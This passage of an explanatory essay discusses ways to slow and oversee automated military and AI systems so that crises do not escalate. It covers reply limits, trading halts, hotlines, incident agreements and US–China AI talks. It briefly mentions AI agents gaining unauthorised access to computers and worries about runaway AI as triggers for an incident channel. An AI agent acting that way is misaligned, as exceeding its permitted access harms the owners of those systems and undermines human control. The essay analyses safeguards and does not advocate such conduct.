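A rule can also limit how many times machines may reply before a person has to decide. In the earlier example of patrol drones, where each reply was 10 per cent stronger than the last, the exchange grew to 5.6 times its original size in three minutes. If each side's drones could reply only three times without an officer's approval, the exchange would stop at about 1.8 times its original size. If only one side had this rule, it would stop at just under twice the original size, because the other side would have nothing further to answer. The limit would have to cover all of a side's drones together, because a swarm of 100 drones with three replies each could reply 300 times without approval.

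The officer must then make a real decision. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people watched for events on a display, some with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events when it failed to alert them, and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other instruments that were always right. Militaries call for a human in the loop partly to catch software errors, but using the software can make the human less likely to notice them.

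One remedy is to have officers write down their own assessment before they see the program's. Similarly, Mallery wanted computers in foreign ministries to check people's reasoning, and people to check the computers' conclusions. He thought a program could be especially useful in a crisis, when officials fix on one option, because it could point out others they had ignored. Making an independent assessment takes longer than approving a recommendation, but without one, the required human decision may only add delay.

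### Trading halts as a test of pauses

Stock exchanges have much more experience with compulsory pauses than militaries do. The Chicago exchange's five-second pause in 2010 helped end the fall in futures, but longer market-wide halts have had mixed results.

The United States introduced circuit breakers, which halt stock trading when prices fall too far, after the 1987 crash. On 27 October 1997, the Dow Jones index fell by 350 points and trading stopped for half an hour. When trading resumed, the index fell another 200 points in about 25 minutes, which closed the market for the day. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam had described a possible reason three years earlier. Traders who expect a halt may sell sooner to avoid being trapped by it, and their sales make the halt more likely, which economists call the magnet effect.

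China's stock market halts are the clearest warning that pauses can backfire. From 1 January 2016, a 5 per cent rise or fall in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move stopped it for the rest of the day. A 7 per cent fall closed the market on 4 January, the first trading day. On 7 January the index reached the first limit about 12 minutes after the market opened, and the second a minute or two after trading resumed. The securities regulator suspended the system that evening, saying that the halts had encouraged some investors to trade early and had done more harm than good.

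The fall also had causes other than the halts. The index fell by about 5 per cent again on 11 January, when no halts were in force. But the halts were poorly designed. A market that had just reopened after falling 5 per cent would close for the day if it fell another two percentage points, so anyone who wanted to sell had good reason to hurry.

The current American limits are further apart, at 7, 13 and 20 per cent. In March 2020 the market fell to the first limit on four days, stopping trading for 15 minutes each time, but never reached the second. A working group from the exchanges and the securities industry concluded that the halts had helped to calm the market, and found little sign of a magnet effect. The exchanges had an interest in that conclusion, and nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without the halts. But the contrast with China suggests that a pause is less likely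 to cause a rush if the next limit is much further away.

A military pause could prompt attacks just before it starts. If two armies expect a ceasefire at noon, and each will keep whatever it holds then, both have a reason to attack at eleven. They would have much less reason if the agreement required both to return to the positions they held before the clash. A pause that leaves each side able to retaliate is also safer than one that might trap its forces on the ground. The trigger for a military pause is harder to define than the trigger for a trading halt, because traders can all see the same share index but armies may disagree about who crossed a border first.

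### Faster restraint

Besides pausing, governments can make better use of the time they already have by getting reliable information sooner. In the earlier example of a misread exercise, the alarm halved each day and each government replied with one and a half times what remained. If both wait 12 hours before replying, each has a gain of about 1.06 and the loop gain is 1.12, so the scare slowly grows. If a hotline brought explanations fast enough to halve the alarm every six hours, each gain would be about 0.38 and the loop gain 0.14. The scare would then fade quickly, even though the governments reacted just as fast as before.

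The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after slow messages had hindered talks during the Cuban Missile Crisis. In June 1967, Israel, at war with its Arab neighbours, attacked the American ship *Liberty* by mistake, and American carriers launched aircraft towards the ship. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why the aircraft were in the air. Soviet leaders might otherwise have thought that America was joining the war.

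A hotline helps only if the two sides use it. In March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. The two militaries had a hotline, but India did not publicly admit the accident until two days later, and Pakistan complained that it had received no immediate explanation. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Leaders may refuse to talk during a crisis because they are angry, want to show displeasure, or have not yet agreed on what to say. Pakistan did not retaliate for the missile, and the two days of silence did no lasting harm, but they might have if both sides had had automated air defences.

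Incident agreements are meant to settle some of these questions beforehand. In the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, the American and Soviet navies promised to keep their ships out of each other's way, avoid mock attacks and meet every year to discuss complaints. Horowitz judges that it reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly". He proposes a similar Autonomous Incidents Agreement, in which countries would share information about military systems that use machine learning, especially those already in the field. A country whose drone had strayed could then use an established procedure to explain what happened.

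The explanation would be harder to believe than a naval captain's because, as Horowitz points out, it is difficult to prove that something was an accident when software was responsible. A government could also use the procedure to disguise a deliberate probe as a fault. Horowitz thinks the agreement would work best in peacetime, when both sides have more reason to be open. Regular peacetime reports might still help later, since a rival has some reason to believe a country's report of a fault if that country has reported ten similar ones in the past year.

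AI can also speed up restraint within a country by helping officers check warnings sooner. But Horowitz expects trust in such software to go through three stages. At first, people will trust it too much, which makes its false alarms dangerous. After some failures, they may trust it too little, even though it has improved, and ignore it when it correctly identifies a false alarm. Their trust will match its performance only later, with training and experience.

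A government could reduce the danger of the first stage by using AI only to cast doubt on warnings. The program could point out that a radar had detected nothing or that the numbers looked artificial, but its output could never count as one of the two independent signs of an attack. It might wrongly dismiss a real attack, which would be serious, but a country whose submarines could still retaliate could survive that better than mistaking a false alarm for a real attack.

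### Keeping a clash from spreading

If a fast exchange does begin, separate command systems for nuclear and conventional operations would help keep it from reaching nuclear forces. Horowitz warns that it can reach them when a country runs both kinds of operations through the same systems. An attacker who wants to blind the other side's drones might hit a satellite that also carries nuclear orders or warns of missile launches, and the victim could reasonably take this for the start of a nuclear strike.

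Giving nuclear forces their own network costs money, because a country has to build and protect two networks. It also goes against the main purpose of military AI, which is to bring all the available information together. And if an enemy knows which satellites serve only nuclear forces, it knows which ones to attack if it wants to disarm those forces. A promise not to attack those satellites might help in a small war but would help less in a desperate one.

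Lower alert levels increase the time physically needed to launch an attack. If crews need hours to prepare missiles or bombers, a false alarm can't lead to a launch within minutes, whatever a computer recommends. But in a crisis, a country that starts to restore its alert level may frighten its rival into doing the same. Whoever finishes first has a temporary advantage, which gives both sides a reason to rush. The risk is smaller when some forces, such as submarines at sea, can survive an attack without being on alert.

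AI might eventually make submarines less safe by making them easier to find. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, describes a scenario, not a forecast, in which by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040, sensors would have made a century's worth of progress at the old rate, before the last of America's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment. Horowitz doubts that submarines will become easy to find soon, because tracking them would take a huge number of quiet, long-lasting sensors, and AI alone does not solve the problems of powering those sensors and communicating underwater.

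### Agreements and talks up to November 2026

Governments have gone furthest on nuclear launch decisions. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes the agreement more broadly, as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. Under the narrower version, a government could still use AI to interpret warnings, which would shape what the president believes. Neither version includes a way to verify compliance.

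The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers much more than nuclear weapons. The United States launched it in February 2023, and 60 countries have endorsed it, according to Horowitz. It calls for safeguards such as the ability to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off, which would strengthen restraint. But it is not legally binding, and neither China nor Russia was among its early supporters. An initial version called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the version other countries endorsed left this out.

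The United Nations has moved slowly. In December 2024, the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold consultations on autonomous weapons. In late 2025, it passed another resolution on these weapons and one on the risks of AI in nuclear command, but the United States and Russia voted against both. These resolutions are not binding. A separate group in Geneva was asked to draft elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons before a review conference in November 2026. It decides by consensus, so any major military power can block a rule it dislikes.

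The United States and China have tried to deal with accidents more directly. Their first attempt, at talks in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls, according to four people who attended. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Interest revived in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems.

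On 25 September 2026, after Xi visited Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a separate channel for reporting incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House gave no starting date and did not say which incidents would qualify or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

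Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* had different ideas about the channel's purpose. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said news of an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly. None of these uses is quite what Horowitz's agreement would cover, so a channel for runaway AI agents could work well and still not help when two patrol drones collide.

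Triolo also explained that each government would first need a system requiring its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two governments would have to agree on a threshold for passing reports on. A hotline cannot shorten a delay like the 84 days in the Australian Medicare case, because nobody can pass on a warning until someone notices the problem.

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that the United States and China were setting up a direct channel for prompt warnings and expected to discuss how to keep human judgement "firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.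 An alert adds no restraint if nobody is there to receive it, or if the official who receives it has no authority to halt anything.

Xi met Trump again in Shenzhen on 19 November and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. They then held their first three-way meeting with Vladimir Putin. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reports that their joint declaration promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no deadline or format. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had expired in February.

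At the same meeting, Xi called for mechanisms to prevent and manage crises. He warned that mistrust could turn minor friction into major conflict, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*. His warning is close to Mallery's point about small disturbances. The US and China were still competing hard over the technology. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

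### The risk of slowing down alone

Commanders under missile attack do not want to wait for approval, and a military that adds pauses while its rival does not may lose aircraft, bases or a war. The Pentagon's January 2026 memo makes this case for speed in general, and the American campaign against Iran showed how quickly a faster side can destroy its opponent's means of striking back.

A military can slow its attacks without slowing its defences. For example, it can let air defences shoot down incoming missiles automatically but require a person to approve any strike on the other side's territory. Interception protects forces while that person decides, so faster defences can make slower retaliation easier to accept. This works less well for weapons that can both defend and attack, because a rival cannot tell whether a drone has orders to defend a convoy or attack a harbour.

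When each side acts only in response to the other, a pause by one also slows its rival. If both take a minute to reply, a full round takes two minutes. If one side waits an hour instead, the round takes 61 minutes, and both governments have more time to ask questions. A pause does not slow a rival that is carrying out a planned attack regardless of what the other side does. A government can therefore wait safely only if it could still retaliate after a first strike. A country that could not retaliate has a good reason to refuse to wait, and promises about AI will not remove that reason.

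Unilateral restraint has worked before. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush took American bombers and some missiles off alert, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. Neither side had to sign a treaty or accept inspections. The episode shows that a rival may reciprocate, but relations were unusually good and the Soviet Union was close to collapse, so it is of little help in predicting what would happen in a tense confrontation over Taiwan.

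### Checking that a rival has slowed down

Outsiders cannot see a delay in software, and Horowitz notes that nobody can directly observe how much autonomy a system has. A government could demonstrate a drone that waits for human approval, then remove that requirement with an update the same night. Watching how fast its forces react in peacetime would not show how fast they would react in a war, because the government could add a delay for routine patrols and remove it when fighting starts.

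Opening the software to inspection might make matters worse. Horowitz warns that disclosure could reveal military capabilities or help a rival make its own AI more reliable, and therefore more effective. American officials who worry about China overtaking them would be especially reluctant to allow it.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement regulates behaviour that other crews can see, so it could be a model for limits that don't depend on inspecting software. An agreement on drones could set a minimum distance from the other side's ships or ban flights that imitate an attack. Radar operators could detect a violation without knowing whether a person or a program had caused it. Physical delays are also easier to check than software. If a country stores weapons away from the aircraft that would carry them, satellites might see crews loading them. Neither approach would verify a promise that a human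 approves every strike, so the promises on nuclear command remain statements of intent.

Some useful controls need no verification. A government can test its own systems before it deploys them. Mallery proposed something like an environmental impact assessment for AI in critical roles, in which public bodies like those that regulate medicines and pollution would consider the effect on the international system as well as on the organisation using the software. Even without access to the rival's programs, these bodies could check whether their own side's replies tend to be stronger than the moves they answer, and a government can correct that in its own interest.

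### Pauses that delay correction

A pause can do harm if it also delays the actions that would calm a crisis. In 2010, firms that stopped trading to check their data took away buyers the market needed. Old information can also make a government overcorrect, as when it cut its border patrols based on day-old reports. Suppose a drone is flying towards a border by mistake. If every new order needs two officers' approval, the order to turn back waits as long as an order to attack.

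Militaries could make attacks harder to order than to call off. An attack could require two signatures and a ten-minute wait, while any officer could recall a drone at once. Sensors and hotlines would keep working during the wait so that people had new information when it ended. But if recalls were easy, enemy hackers could send a false order to turn back and clear the sky before an attack. A military that feared this would want to check recall orders too. Those checks would have to be fast, so this is one case where quicker software would clearly strengthen restraint.
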